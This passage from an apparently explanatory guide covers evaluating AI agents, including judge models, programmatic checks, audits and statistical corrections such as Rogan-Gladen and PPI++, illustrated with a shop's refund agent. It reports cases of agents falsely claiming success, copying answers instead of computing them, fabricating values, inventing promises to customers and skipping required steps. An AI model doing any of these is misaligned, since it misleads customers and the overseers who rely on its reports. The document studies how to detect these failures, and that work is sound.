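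*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) reports a much better result for a judge on a task close to the shop's. A scripted agent handles refund requests in six steps and always follows the procedure. A program then inserts one error into a correct run, such as a refund issued without an eligibility check. In 200 of the 300 faulty runs, the agent's final reply was the same as in the correct run. A fairly small judge, told to check each step, caught the error in all 200 of these runs and raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs.

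When the same model saw only the request and the reply, it couldn't tell faulty runs from correct ones. It flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of error, but it flagged the matching correct runs equally often. An even smaller judge that saw every step flagged all 100 correct runs.

So a model can apply a written procedure under the right conditions. Mohammadi's runs have six steps and involve one known kind of procedure, while agents on Claw-Eval's general tasks typically made 10 to 18 tool calls and faced different rules in each task. The shop's refund runs may be closer to Mohammadi's. But a few lines of code can check a rule such as "verification before refund", so a model judge would add little.

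### Did Claw-Eval's judge favor its own family?

Claw-Eval's 38 dialogue tasks use Claude Opus 4.6 as both the simulated user and the judge, and Claude Opus 4.6 also ranked first on them. To test whether the judge had favored its own model family, Ye and colleagues reran three models with Gemini 3.1 Pro in both roles, and then with GPT-5.4. The table shows the share of tasks that each model passed in all three runs.

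| Simulated user and judge | Agent using Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro | Agent using GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 68.4% | 65.8% | 60.5% |
| Gemini | 63.2% | 57.9% | 55.3% |
| GPT | 50.0% | 34.2% | 47.4% |

Claude came first every time, and its lead was no larger when models from its own family served as the judge and simulated user. This is evidence against a large bias toward Claude, but it can't rule out a small one, because with 38 tasks a lead of 2.6 points is a single task. GPT-5.4 moved from last place to second when models from its own family filled both roles. That could be due to the judge or the simulated user, since the two changed together.

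### When the check and the judge disagree

Suppose the shop's check compares the payment record with the expected one, and its judge decides from the transcript whether the agent handled the request properly. Each combination of results suggests a different explanation.

| | Judge passes the run | Judge fails the run |
|---|---|---|
| Check passes the run | The run is probably good, unless both graders missed the same fault. | The agent left the right record but misled the customer or skipped a step, or the judge was too strict. |
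| Check fails the run | The judge believed a false claim, or the check rejected a valid result. | The run probably failed, or the task is faulty. |

Averaging the two scores would hide these differences. A run gets 0.5 whether it passes only the check or only the judge, but the first may call for better explanations and the second for a refund that the customer never received. It makes sense for people to read the disagreements first, because at least one grader has probably made a mistake or detected something the other couldn't. Podivilov and colleagues point out that brittle shortcuts and skipped steps remain visible in the transcript even when the check has passed.

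A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that two graders see the same thing. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a rule-based check and a model judge each decided whether agents' answers were grounded in the results of their tool calls. They agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 runs. But the check called only 20.9% of the answers grounded and the judge only 6.4%, so they would often have agreed on "not grounded" by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

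κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. With these rates pₑ is 75.4%, so κ is 0.09.

The same figures imply that both graders accepted about 2.5% of the answers as grounded and both rejected about 75%. Only the check accepted another 18.5% or so, and only the judge accepted about 4%. About three fifths of the answers the judge accepted had therefore failed the check, which conflicts with *AgentLTL*'s suggestion that the judge treated the check's condition as necessary but not sufficient. The two graders were measuring largely different things, and a team would have to read some of the answers to learn which of them, if either, was measuring groundedness.

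### Auditing the judge's high scores

A model judge may give credit for work the agent never did. A team can look for these mistakes after grading by comparing the judge's grades with evidence from the run, without replacing the judge.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniStepBench*, published in September 2026, did this with 233 tasks and 42 models. Code alone grades 125 of the tasks and a judge alone grades 73. The other 35 get a hybrid score,

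score = w × check score + (1 − w) × judge score

with w fixed for each task in advance. The judge, a Qwen model, took part in grading 4,096 of the 9,218 runs.

Fixed rules then searched those 4,096 runs for suspicious positive scores, such as credit for an empty output, a missing file or a run in which the agent did nothing of substance. The rules flagged 182 runs. A second judge from another model family, Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed each flagged run using its transcript, final files, rubric and the first judge's reasons. It found 143 of the scores unsupported, and Liu and colleagues set them to zero.

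In 86 of the 143 runs, the agent got stuck in a loop until it reached its text limit, and the judge gave it credit anyway. In 20, the agent only wrote text that looked like a tool call. One task asked the agent to find out what disease the author of a pictured book had died of and save the answer to a file. The agent wrote a command containing the right answer but never ran it, so there was no file, and the judge still gave it full marks.

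In another 26 runs, the judge mistook the rubric's answer for the agent's. One agent had to find odd values in a table and replied that there weren't any. The rubric listed two, and the judge wrote that the agent had correctly identified both. The shop could have the same problem if its rubric stated the correct refund amount and the judge credited the agent with mentioning it when it hadn't.

The 143 scores removed by the audit came from only 3.5% of the runs that a judge helped to grade, but 124 of them belonged to models running on a single local processor. Based on the numbers of tasks and models, the judge helped to grade 1,241 runs by these local models and 2,855 by hosted commercial ones, so the audit removed about 10% of the scores in the first group and 0.7% in the second. Without the audit, the weaker agents would have gained the most. Ten of the 12 local models come from the same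 Qwen family as the judge, which may have contributed to the imbalance, although endless loops and unexecuted commands are also to be expected from weak models with little memory.

To test the audit, Liu and colleagues had human experts score 100 runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first judge's scores differed from the experts' by 0.098 on average, and the audited scores differed by 0.049. The sample was deliberately chosen to cover a range of scores, kinds of task and types of model, so these figures don't describe the average run.

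The audit can only lower a score, so it doesn't correct runs that the judge graded too harshly. It also misses undeserved credit that triggers none of its rules. When it does lower a score, it sets the whole score to zero, including any part of a hybrid score that the agent earned from the programmatic checks. For refunds, a suitable rule would flag every run that the judge passed even though the payment system shows no successful refund or the agent sent no final message. The shop could then send those few runs to a second judge or a person.

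### Letting models label and rules decide

A team can also let a fixed rule make the final decision. The judge model answers a narrow question about the evidence, and the rule turns that answer into a verdict. At the shop, the model might read the agent's last message and record that the agent claims to have refunded $48 to the original card. Code then looks for that refund and fails the run if it isn't there, however convincing the message was.

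Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, built an audit of benchmark scores on this principle in October 2026. It leaves the recorded score alone and applies four tests to it:

- Does the benchmark's own grader give a full pass again when it is rerun on the saved output?
- Can the values in the answer be traced to something the agent computed or read, where the task required it?
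- Does the agent's claim of success match the regraded result?
- Do five more runs of the task all land in the same band (pass, partial or fail)?

A pass is trusted only if it clears all four tests. Sediqin and colleagues call this "a gate, not a score" and do not average the tests, because a wrong answer, an unearned pass, a false claim and an unstable result each call for a different response. Models help assign labels, such as whether an untraced value was made up. Any label that affects a verdict needs at least two of three votes, and fixed rules handle the rest.

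One example shows why a single test isn't enough. An agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks on a medical task. The grader confirmed the pass, and the agent's claim of success was true. But the answer was in the task's instructions, and the agent had copied it, although the task required computing it. In five more runs, the agent passed three times and failed twice.

Sediqin and colleagues applied the tests to five agents on each of two benchmarks: Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

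| | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Passes recorded by the benchmark | 84 | 180 |
| Left after regrading and repeated runs | 34 | 90 |
| Left after all four tests | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |

The regrading and repetition tests need no model judgment when applied to a run, except for labels that a model gave in advance to the conditions in each grader. These two tests alone account for 50 of the 65 rejections on the first benchmark and 90 of the 104 on the second, so most of the rejections don't depend on the judge.

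Some of the 77% of passes on Agents' Last Exam that failed the checks may still have been valid. Ten of the 84 passes failed because their graders couldn't be rerun offline. Excluding them, the trusted share is 25.7%. Others failed because the agent didn't repeat its success, which is stronger evidence about the agent's reliability than about whether the recorded run was valid. On Terminal-Bench, this was the most common reason for failure, affecting 68 of the 180 passes.

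The reliability test is itself unreliable. In one set of repeats, Claude Sonnet 4.6's results changed band on 25.3% of 87 tasks. In a second set, on 50 tasks drawn at random from the 87, they changed on 46.0%. The rule also checks only whether the repeats agree with one another, so one pass counted as trusted even though the agent scored 0 in all five repeats. A judge might have noticed that something was wrong, but the fixed rule was not written to check for this.

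Sediqin and colleagues checked by hand all 63 verdicts of unearned answers for two of the agents on Agents' Last Exam, and all 24 on Terminal-Bench, and confirmed every one. To see what the test misses, they planted the correct answer in runs that had been clean. The test caught 36 of 38 cases where the answer just appeared in the output, but only 2 of 45 where a script had written it. It will therefore usually miss an agent that puts a made-up number into a short program and runs the program.

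### When a second grader adds little

Anthropic compares layers of evaluation to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. A second layer helps only if it catches failures that the first one misses. Suppose the shop's check misses 10% of bad runs and its judge misses 20%. If their misses are independent, only 2% of bad runs will get past both. If the judge misses every run that the check misses, 10% will still get through, so the shop pays for the judge without catching any more bad runs.

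Mohammadi's refund desk has a gap of this kind. In 50 of the faulty runs, the agent's reply included an invented promise, which was always one of four sentences. The rule-based checker caught none of these runs because it doesn't read replies. The judge that checked each step did read them but caught only nine. It flagged one of the four sentences every time it appeared, but the other three only once in 42 runs.

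Of the 300 faulty runs, the checker caught 200 and the judge caught 257. Requiring both to accept a run would have caught 259, only two more than the judge alone. To catch the remaining 41, the shop needs to ask the judge a different question more than it needs another grader. For example, the judge could list each promise in the reply and find the policy line or tool result that supports it.

In Claw-Eval's blinded review, the students checked the disputed cases and 100 others on which the hybrid grader and the lone judge had agreed. They overturned five of the agreed verdicts, including two in which both graders had missed a real problem. A team that has people review only the disagreements would miss such cases, so it should also have them review a random sample of runs that both graders passed.

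Two graders can also agree because one was given the other's answer. If the judge's instructions include the line "refund check: passed", the judge may assume the run succeeded and review the conversation less critically. Its agreement then adds no evidence, and the shop may unknowingly count the same check twice. Sediqin and colleagues acknowledge a related dependence in their design. Their honesty test relies on the regraded result, so an error in regrading can make an honest agent look dishonest.

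The judge needs the facts that the check used in order to grade whether the agent described them correctly. The shop can give it the payment record and leave out the check's verdict. To test whether seeing the verdict affects the grades, the shop can have the judge grade the same 50 transcripts twice, once with the true verdict and once with the verdict reversed. If the grades for clarity and accuracy change with the verdict, the verdict is influencing the judge.

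## How can a judge's score be corrected for its errors?

If the shop knows how often its judge makes each kind of mistake, it can estimate the agent's true success rate from the judge's pass rate. To measure those error rates, it needs a calibration set, a batch of runs that both the judge and a trusted source have graded. The set might have 200 runs, while the judge alone grades thousands more.

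The trusted grades, or labels, can come from experts who read the transcript and look up the payment, or from programmatic checks where these are reliable. Code can label thousands of runs by whether the right refund went through, at almost no cost, but these labels can correct the judge's score only if that score measures the same thing.

The correction applies only to the overall rate. The shop still won't know which of the judge's passes were mistakes.

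### From the true rate to the raw score

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9, so it passes 90% of good runs, and a specificity of 0.7, so it fails 70% of bad ones. If an agent succeeds in 800 of 1,000 runs, the judge passes 720 of the good runs and 60 of the 200 bad ones, or 780 in all. If a weaker agent succeeds in 700 runs, the judge passes 630 good runs and 90 bad ones, or 720 in all. The judge therefore reports success rates of 78% and 72% when the true rates are 80% and 70%, which shrinks the gap between the agents from ten points to six.

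With θ for the true success rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, the raw score is

p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

which rearranges to

p = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × θ

The factor Se + Sp − 1 is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Here it is 0.6, so the difference between two agents' scores is 60% of the true difference in their success rates. This judge overstates the success rate of agents that succeed less than 75% of the time and understates it for better ones. For example, an agent with a true success rate of 30% would score 48%.

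### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the equation for θ gives

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The corrected score is (0.78 − 0.3) / 0.6, or 80%, for the first agent and (0.72 − 0.3) / 0.6, or 70%, for the second. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recommend it for model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

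In practice, the shop has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from its calibration set, and errors in those estimates carry over into the corrected score. If the judge grades n runs and the calibration set has m₁ good runs and m₀ bad ones, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

With 1,000 judged runs and 100 labels of each kind, the 95% interval around the corrected score of 80% is about plus or minus 9.4 points. Judging an unlimited number of runs would only narrow it to about plus or minus 8.4 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the calibration set.

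Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with these error rates 10,000 times at each of 21 true success rates. Their corrected intervals, which include a small adjustment for limited samples, contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few of the 21 rates.

They also suggest choosing the mix of labels to suit the judge. Under their rule, this example would use about 134 good runs and 66 bad ones, which would narrow the interval to 8.8 points.

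If the agent succeeds 80% of the time, experts have to label about 500 randomly chosen runs to find 100 bad ones, which can be expensive. Those 500 labels would give the success rate to within about 3.5 points without a judge. The Rogan-Gladen correction makes more sense if the shop can reuse old labels on new versions of the agent, or if code can find the bad runs cheaply.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge is more precise than the same number of human labels used directly. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% even when the agent's true success rate is 50%, and above about 89% when it is 80%. None of seven judges met this condition on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models answered better. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

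### Starting from the labels instead

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) is a way to combine a few trusted labels with many cheap predictions. The version that suits judges best is PPI++, by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023). It starts from the success rate in the labeled runs and uses the judge to reduce the effect of luck in which runs the shop happened to label:

estimate = success rate in labeled runs + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other runs − judge's pass rate on the labeled runs)

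Suppose experts label 200 randomly chosen runs and find that 84% succeeded. The judge passes 81% of those 200 and 78% of another 1,000. The labeled runs were apparently a little easier than the rest, so the estimate should come down. With λ at 0.47, it becomes 84 − 0.47 × (81 − 78), or 82.6%.

The weight λ depends on how useful the judge is. When λ is 0, the method ignores the judge and uses only the labels. When λ is 1, it is the original form of PPI, which gives the judge's verdicts full weight and then subtracts their average error. PPI++ chooses λ to minimize the variance, so with enough data, a bad judge doesn't make the estimate less precise than the labels alone would.

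*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives variance formulas for these methods. For the shop's judge, with 200 randomly chosen labels, 1,000 other judged runs and a true rate of 80%, the formulas give the following intervals.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Labels alone | ± 5.5 points |
| Original PPI | ± 5.8 points |
| PPI++ | ± 4.7 points |
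| Rogan-Gladen | ± 8.9 points |

Chen and colleagues proved that for pass-or-fail grades and large samples, the Rogan-Gladen correction is less precise than PPI unless the judge is perfect, and that no standard method is more precise than a well-tuned PPI++. Rogan-Gladen's disadvantage is largest for weak judges. In their simulations, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++ when the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6.

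PPI++ also works directly with numerical scores. The Rogan-Gladen correction needs categories, and a six-grade scale requires estimating, for each correct grade, how often the judge assigns each of the others.

### How much work the judge saves

In the example above, the judge made 200 labels worth about 278. The general formula, as given by Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, is

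effective labels = m / (1 − ρ² × (1 − m/N))

where m is the number of labeled runs, N is the number of runs in total, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the labels. Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4 and considers it too poor to use below 0.2. The shop's judge agrees with the labels on 86% of runs, which sounds good, but its ρ² is only 0.34. Most runs are good, so a judge that passed everything would agree on 80%.

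*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) reports a similar gain on real data. Experts had labeled 568 conversations with AI assistants as safe or risky. They called 52.5% risky, while the judge called 65.5% risky. Using 100 of the expert labels and the judge's verdicts on the rest, variants of PPI++ gave estimates as precise as those from 143 to 157 expert labels alone. The best result came from dividing the conversations by subject, such as finance or programming, and choosing λ separately for each. The shop could do the same with refunds, exchanges and missing parcels.

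Adding a judge does not always reduce the number of human labels needed. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared judges' scores with workers' ratings and found that adding the judge gave no consistent gain in precision and widened the intervals at every labeling budget. In Chen and colleagues' test on Chatbot Arena votes, PPI++ produced 90% intervals 27 to 30 points wide. The 41 to 49 human votes used for calibration would alone have given intervals about 24 to 26 points wide by the usual formula. The judges in that test were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46.

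### When the labeled runs are different from the new ones

PPI++ needs labeled runs that are comparable to the unlabeled ones, and the simplest way to get them is to pick the runs to label at random. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the predictions must come from a model developed independently of the data being analyzed. If the shop rewrites the judge's instructions after seeing its mistakes on the 200 labeled runs, the judge will look better on those runs than on the rest. Arawjo therefore advises tuning the judge on a separate set.

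PPI++ can be inaccurate when the agent's success rate has changed since the runs were labeled. Suppose the shop labeled 200 runs when its agent succeeded 60% of the time, and the judge passed 66% of them. The agent now succeeds 80% of the time, and the judge passes 78%. With λ at 0.53, PPI++ estimates 60 + 0.53 × (78 − 66), or about 66%, which is much further from the true 80% than the judge's raw score of 78%. The Rogan-Gladen correction still gives 80%, because it uses the old labels only to measure the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues favor it for this reason.

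Lee et al. and Chen et al. recommend different methods because they assume different situations. If the shop can label a random sample of current runs, PPI++ is more precise. If it has only old labels, PPI++ is unsafe, but the Rogan-Gladen correction is valid as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

That last condition is strict, because specificity depends on the kinds of failure as well as on the judge. Im found ten runs in which both human annotators agreed that the agent had taken an action it should have refused. Both of the tested judges passed all ten, but the benchmark's database check marked them all as failures.

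Suppose the shop's judge has the same blind spot. In 1,000 runs, the agent crashes 140 times and issues 60 forbidden refunds. The judge detects every crash but misses every forbidden refund, so its specificity is 140/200, or 0.7. Engineers then fix 100 of the crashes. The true success rate rises to 90%, but specificity falls to 0.4 because most of the remaining failures are forbidden refunds. The raw score is 87%, and applying the old calibration gives 95%.

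Nobody changed the judge in this example. To reduce the problem, Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the judge's accuracy separately for different groups of runs. The shop can tell from the delivery date which requests the policy forbids, so it could calibrate the judge separately on those requests or use code to check them instead.

### Reusing one calibration for two agents

A judge's error rates can differ between agents, so a correction based on one agent may be wrong for another. Suppose the shop calibrates its judge on an agent that actually succeeds 80% of the time, then tests a second agent that succeeds 70% of the time. The second agent writes more persuasively, so the judge's specificity for it falls to 0.5. The judge passes 63% of all runs correctly and 15% by mistake, for a raw score of 78%, the same as the first agent's. Using the first agent's calibration, the shop corrects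 both scores to 80% and wrongly concludes that the agents are equally good. With the second agent's own specificity, its corrected score would be (0.78 − 0.5) / 0.4, or 70%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a formula for this error. If ΔSe and ΔSp are the second agent's sensitivity and specificity minus the first's, and J is measured on the first, then with enough data the second agent's corrected score is off by

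[θ × ΔSe − (1 − θ) × ΔSp] / J

Here that is 0.3 × 0.2 / 0.6, or ten points too high.

A shared calibration also can't change which agent is ahead. When the shop subtracts one corrected score from the other, specificity cancels out of the numerator, and the result is the raw difference divided by J. If the judge scores the worse agent higher, the correction widens that agent's apparent lead. Switching to PPI++ doesn't help. Fiedler shows that with a shared calibration, PPI++ is unbiased only when λ = 1/J, which makes it the same as the Rogan-Gladen correction.

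Fiedler demonstrated the problem on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. A judge read each model's reasoning without seeing the final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct choice. Because the benchmark has an answer key, Fiedler could compare every estimate with the true value.

On the biology test questions, Gemma was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%, so Gemma's true lead was 4.8 points. The table shows each method's results with Mistral Large as the judge and a third of the questions as the calibration set.

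| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with Qwen's calibration for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, each model calibrated separately | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, each model calibrated separately | +14.2 | +9.0 to +19.5 |

The shared calibration put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen, with an interval far from zero. The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 75% of Gemma's, so its raw scores already favored the wrong model. Dividing by Qwen's J of 0.38 then made Qwen's false lead about 2.6 times as large. Fiedler stresses the judge's low specificity for Gemma, but the two models differ much more in sensitivity in the reported figures.

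PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated Gemma's lead, and the interval it gave did not contain the true value. It gave nearly the same estimate, +13.3, with a different judge. PPI++ relies mostly on the labels when a judge is weak, so it probably overstated the lead because the calibration questions happened to suit Gemma better than the test questions did.

### Two diagnostics

Fiedler proposes checking two values before trusting a corrected comparison. The first is J for each agent, with a confidence interval, because a low J makes the corrected scores unstable. The second is ΔJ, the difference between the agents' J values. If the confidence interval for ΔJ excludes zero, the agents shouldn't share a calibration.

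In the biology test, both diagnostics showed a clear problem. J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference between them ran from −0.46 to −0.13.

An interval for ΔJ that includes zero is weaker evidence. On the mathematics questions, Gemma was ahead by only 0.3 points. J was 0.40 for one model and 0.52 for the other, and the interval for ΔJ just included zero. The shared calibration still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0.

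Important differences can go undetected when the calibration set is small. In the shop's example, J is 0.6 for the first agent and 0.4 for the second. With 100 good and 100 bad runs labeled for each agent, the interval for the difference would be about 0.04 to 0.36, which just excludes zero. With half as many labels, the interval would include zero, and the shop could miss a change that erased a ten-point lead.

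ΔJ can also be zero when the judge treats the agents very differently. Suppose the judge passes all of the persuasive agent's good runs, raising sensitivity to 1.0, but specificity falls to 0.6. J is still 0.6, but the agent's true success rate of 70% appears as 82%, and applying the old calibration raises it to 87%. Persuasive writing could easily have this effect, since it may help good and bad runs alike. The shop should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, as well as their sum. Fiedler recommends reporting all of them.

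These checks require labels for both agents, so sharing a calibration saves much less labeling. Once the shop has those labels, it might as well calibrate each agent separately and use PPI++. Arawjo advises randomly choosing which tasks to label, labeling both agents' runs on the same tasks, and collecting at least 30 labels for each agent.

### Agreement is not enough

A judge's raw scores can be riskier to use when the judge agrees more closely with people, yet researchers often report close agreement and then use the raw scores. In Arawjo's simulations with biased judges, raw scores on rating scales produced the most false findings of a difference between systems when agreement was almost perfect. This is probably because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias toward one system looks statistically significant.

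Bias can also hide a real improvement. In one of Arawjo's examples, which uses simulated data, a developer tells an AI interview coach to write more plainly. The true gain is 1.5 points on a 25-point scale, but the raw scores show a loss of 0.08 points because the judge scores longer text higher and the plainer version is shorter. The judge's agreement with human labels is 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which would satisfy most teams. With 15 labels for each version, a PPI correction estimates a gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The developer has to label a random sample but doesn't need to know that the judge favors long answers.

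### Limits of the labels

Programmatic checks produce labels with little effort, but only for the parts of the agent's job that code can check. A judge may be very good at recognizing that a $48 refund went to the original card but poor at recognizing that the agent gave a false reason for refusing one. If the shop measures the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the first task and uses them to correct scores on the second, the corrected scores will look precise but may be wrong by an unknown amount. To correct scores for the agent's explanations, the shop needs people to label explanations.

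People's labels have errors too. In Im's study, two annotators made 360 judgments about customer-service runs, and 80 of them needed adjudication. Im repeated the main comparisons using only the labels the annotators had independently agreed on, and the conclusions held. A shop can do the same to check whether its result depends on disputed cases.

The correction formulas treat the experts' labels as the truth, so any labeling mistakes carry over to the corrected score. Suppose 80% of runs are good and a judge scores every run correctly, but the experts mislabel 5% of the good runs and 5% of the bad ones. Compared with their labels, the judge appears to make errors, and the Rogan-Gladen formula changes its 80% to 77%, the rate the experts would have reported. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or settle their differences by a fixed procedure, and Merad and colleagues list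 disagreement among experts as an unsolved problem for PPI. If the experts can't agree on what a clear explanation is, collecting more labels will only give a more precise estimate of their average opinion.

No correction formula can make a judge useful if it is close to guessing. With a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5, J is 0.1, and a change of one point in the raw score moves the Rogan-Gladen estimate by ten points. In Fiedler's biology test, the separately calibrated interval for Gemma's accuracy ran from 0% to 100%. PPI++ avoids this by setting λ near zero, but then the estimate comes almost entirely from the labels. The shop would do better to improve the judge and measure it again on fresh labels, or to stop using it and have people grade more runs.

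## How is an agent's readiness for release decided?

The shop needs more than a corrected success rate of 82% to decide whether to release its agent. The decision also depends on which tasks the rate covers, how the version that customers use now would do on them, and how much quality the shop is willing to give up for the new version's other advantages.

Many teams decide with less information than that. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) describe how 20 teams they interviewed evaluate agents in use or on trial. Fifteen of the teams had no fixed set of tasks with expected results and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and the rest get the old one. Some teams found a task set too expensive, since collecting and labeling the data can take months. Others customize the agent for every client, so tasks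 written for one client are of little use for the next.

Pan and colleagues also surveyed people who build agents, and 31 of those with an agent in use or on trial said which evaluation methods they used. They could choose more than one. Human review was chosen by 74%, model judges by 52% and rule-based checks by 42%. With so few answers, the order of the last two could easily be due to chance. The respondents came largely from the researchers' own events and networks, and they answered in 2025, so the figures are a rough guide to practice at best. In the interviews, every team that used a model judge combined it with human review. For example, a judge rated its confidence in each output, and experts reviewed the doubtful ones and a random sample of the rest.

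### Building the suite

Anthropic finds that teams put off building a test suite because they think they need hundreds of tasks, and recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple ones drawn from real failures. Good sources are the bug tracker, the support queue and the checks that engineers already do by hand before each release. If the shop's agent sent a refund to the wrong card last month, that conversation becomes a task, with the customer's personal details replaced. A small suite is enough early in development because each change to the agent tends to have a large effect.

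A suite built from failures has a larger share of hard cases than customers' requests do, so its pass rate doesn't measure how often the agent succeeds in use. OpenAI gives this warning about a benchmark it built from production conversations that its earlier models had handled badly. The shop can still use such a suite to compare two versions of its agent, but it needs a random sample of ordinary requests to estimate a success rate.

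Anthropic considers a task clear enough if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on a run. The description also has to mention everything the grader checks. An audit of Terminal-Bench found that a working script could fail if the task didn't say where to save it but the tests looked for it in one particular place. Running the task's reference solution through the graders confirms that the task can be passed.

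The suite needs cases where the agent should act and cases where it shouldn't. When Anthropic built tests for web search in its Claude app, it included questions that call for a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. Testing only the first kind could have led to a model that searches for almost everything. The shop can write its tasks in pairs, such as a refund request for a kettle that arrived 29 days ago and another for a kettle that arrived 31 days ago. An agent that always refunds or always refuses fails one task in each pair.

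Anthropic also recommends keeping a separate *capability suite* of tasks the agent mostly fails, so that there is something to improve. Once the agent handles one of these tasks reliably, it moves to the regression suite, where the pass rate should be nearly 100%.

Combining regression tasks and new tasks into one score can hide a decline on the regression tasks. Suppose the agent passes 99 of 100 regression tasks and 6 of 20 new ones, for a combined score of 87.5%. The next version passes 12 of the new tasks but only 94 of the regression tasks. Its combined score rises to 88.3%, even though it fails five more requests of a kind the shop thought it had solved.

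### From a changed prompt to a release

When an engineer rewords one line in the agent's instructions, the cheapest test is to run the regression suite with only programmatic checks, which costs little enough to do after every change. One failure isn't enough reason to reject the change, because if each of 50 tasks passes 99% of the time, the whole suite passes only 61% of the time. The engineer can rerun a failed task ten times and compare the result with the task's past record. Rerunning it until it passes would hide real damage, because a task whose pass rate has dropped from 99% to 70% will pass at least one of three more runs 97% of the time.

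Changes that survive go into a release candidate, which is tested on the full suite, with several runs per task and a model judge. This is too expensive to do after every edit. According to Podivilov and colleagues, one pass through AgentLens's 32 conversations can cost over $100 with Claude Opus 4.7. The shop should also record each run's cost and duration, since a candidate may match the old score but make twice as many tool calls.

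People then read transcripts to check whether the failures seem fair, meaning it's clear what the agent got wrong. Anthropic doesn't take a score at face value until someone has looked into the details of the test and read some of the runs. The most useful transcripts are those where the two versions got different results, plus a random sample of passes.

The last step is to decide whether to release the agent. The shop should write down its rules for this before it sees any results. Otherwise it will be tempted to decide afterwards that whichever measure went up was the important one. Its rules might look like this.

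| Requirement | Evidence | Rule for release |
|---|---|---|
| No refund before the identity check | Programmatic gate | No failure in 300 runs |
| Correct refunds and correct refusals | Database comparison, both versions on the same tasks | Not worse than the current version by more than 5 points |
| True and clear explanations | Judge's score, corrected with human labels | Whole 95% interval above 85% |
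| Nothing newly broken | Regression suite | Someone has explained every new failure |

The test uses 300 runs because an agent that skips the identity check 1% of the time has only about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent runs without skipping it. A clean record therefore makes a failure rate of 1% or more unlikely. A clean record over 30 runs would only make a rate of 10% or more unlikely.

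Choosing the best of several candidates also inflates its score. Suppose ten candidates are equally good and chance moves each one's score independently, with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the top score will be about 4.6 points too high. Retesting the winner on tasks that nobody used to choose or improve it can correct for this.

A candidate that misses a threshold may still be useful if it is allowed to do less on its own. Pan and colleagues found that 68% of the deployed agents in their survey take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and some of the teams they interviewed gave their agents read-only access to company systems. The shop could let the new version prepare refunds for an employee to approve.

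### Detecting a fall from 80% to 75%

Suppose the current version passes 80% of tasks and the shop wants to notice if a new one would pass only 75%. If each version runs once on its own random sample of tasks, the number of tasks needed per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the fall, known as the test's *power*. With success rates of 0.80 and 0.75, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090 tasks per version.

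With 50 tasks per version, the shop would detect this fall only about 9% of the time. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall only if the success rate dropped to about 55%. Suites of 20 to 50 tasks are therefore enough for an agent early in development but not for a mature one, where most changes move the success rate by a few points.

The shop can manage with fewer tasks by running both versions on the same ones. A task that both versions pass, or both fail, says nothing about which is better, so the noise comes only from tasks where the results differ. If d is the share of such tasks and Δ is the change in the success rate, the number of tasks is

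n = 7.84 × (d − Δ²) / Δ²

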